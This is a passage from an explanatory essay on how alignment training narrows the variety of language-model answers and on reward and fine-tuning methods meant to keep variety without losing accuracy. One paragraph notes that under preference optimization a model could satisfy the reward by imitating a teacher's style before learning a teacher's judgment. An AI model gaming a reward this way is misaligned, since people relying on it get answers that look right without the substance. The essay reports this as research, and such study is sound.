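The theorem also assumes that breadth is desirable for all texts, but people want it only for some requests. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) sorts requests by whether variation helps or harms, and names each kind after a word in its title.

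| Kind of request | What people want | Variation between answers is | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions and reasoning | The correct answer | A fault, because it means error | Madness |
| Stories, brainstorming, open questions | Novelty and usefulness | A merit | Magic |
| Portrayals of social groups | Fair representation | A merit, because uniformity erases or stereotypes | Sin |
| Safety | Reliable limits | A fault, because some answers break the rules | Heaven |

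Ten people who ask for the capital of France should all get Paris, but ten people who ask for a story about a bear should not all get the same story. One reply may need both consistency and variety. Dhingra's example is a question about managing severe chronic pain, where the drug interactions and safe doses should be the same every time, but the range of treatments should be wide. It also matters whether the comparison is between texts or between their results, since two computer programs can differ in every line and be equally good if they give the same correct result.

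The framework explains why researchers can report the same drop in distinct answers as progress on a factual benchmark and as damage in a study of poems. It also suggests that some of the variety lost between answers now appears within individual answers. Dhingra cites work suggesting that current models tend to combine several viewpoints in one answer, which reduces the differences between answers. Someone who asks about pain once is probably better off with the combined answer, though everyone then receives much the same one.

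Factual errors don't always vary, however. A model can give the same wrong birthday a hundred times, and a popular misconception may be its most consistent answer. Errors do often vary, because a model that lacks the answer gives a different one each time, which is why asking GPT-5 the same question twice caught so many of its mistakes. But factual questions call for accuracy, which requires uniformity only when there is one right answer. A request to name a US state has 50 right answers, so a more varied model can be just as accurate.

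### Attempts to reduce errors and keep variety

In principle, a developer can remove falsehoods without making the remaining answers more alike. Suppose a model gives one false answer 40 per cent of the time and three true ones 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the time. If the reward penalises the false answer heavily and scores the true ones equally, their shares rise to about 50, 33 and 17 per cent, in the same 3:2:1 ratio as before. In practice, it is difficult to build a reward that scores good answers equally.

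Kang and colleagues greatly reduced false statements with a conservative reward model, but their counts of true and false facts don't measure whether the texts became more alike. If a model stays accurate partly by being vague, its answers on obscure subjects may well become more similar.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes attempts to increase variety in teachers' work, namely comments on essays and mathematics problems, while tracking accuracy. The researchers measured variety by embedding similarity and by Self-BLEU, which measures how much each text's wording overlaps with the others'. Prompts that asked for diversity cut the overlap by 33.6 per cent and embedding similarity by 28 per cent in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For smaller open models, fine-tuning improved these scores more than prompting did. Across the fine-tuned models, training on example answers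 cut the overlap by 12.6 per cent and embedding similarity by 20.6 per cent.

Quality fell after training on example answers, and only 75 per cent of the essay comments met the criteria for accuracy or relevance. The underlying variety also hardly improved. Two kinds of exercise, which asked pupils to compute or construct something, still made up 96 per cent of the acceptable mathematics problems, and the other seven kinds made up the rest.

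The researchers also tried direct preference optimization. The human-written comments differed in style from the models', so a model could satisfy the preference by learning to sound like a teacher, long before it learned to notice what a teacher would. As a result, the training loss collapsed almost at once.

Other methods change the reward or the training data so that unusual answers count for more. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several. DivPO selects rare but high-quality answers as training examples, Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid outputs, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

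A reward for novelty works like a negative α in Zhang and colleagues' formula. If it lowered the power to 0.5, the probabilities of the three jokes would change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26. But it would also raise the share of answers that are rare because they are bad, so these methods depend on a reliable judge of quality. Judges are least reliable where people's opinions differ.

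*CreativeInstruct* (2026) tries to avoid using a single setting for all text. It starts from an existing method that switches between a base model and its corrected version partway through each answer. Markers in the text show which passages came from the base model. Fine-tuning on these answers is meant to teach one model when to write freely and when to follow instructions closely. The training data comes only from writing tasks, where Dhingra's framework would also allow freedom. But the base model's passages have not been through the correction that removes abuse and invented facts, so measuring variety alone would not be enough to judge the result.
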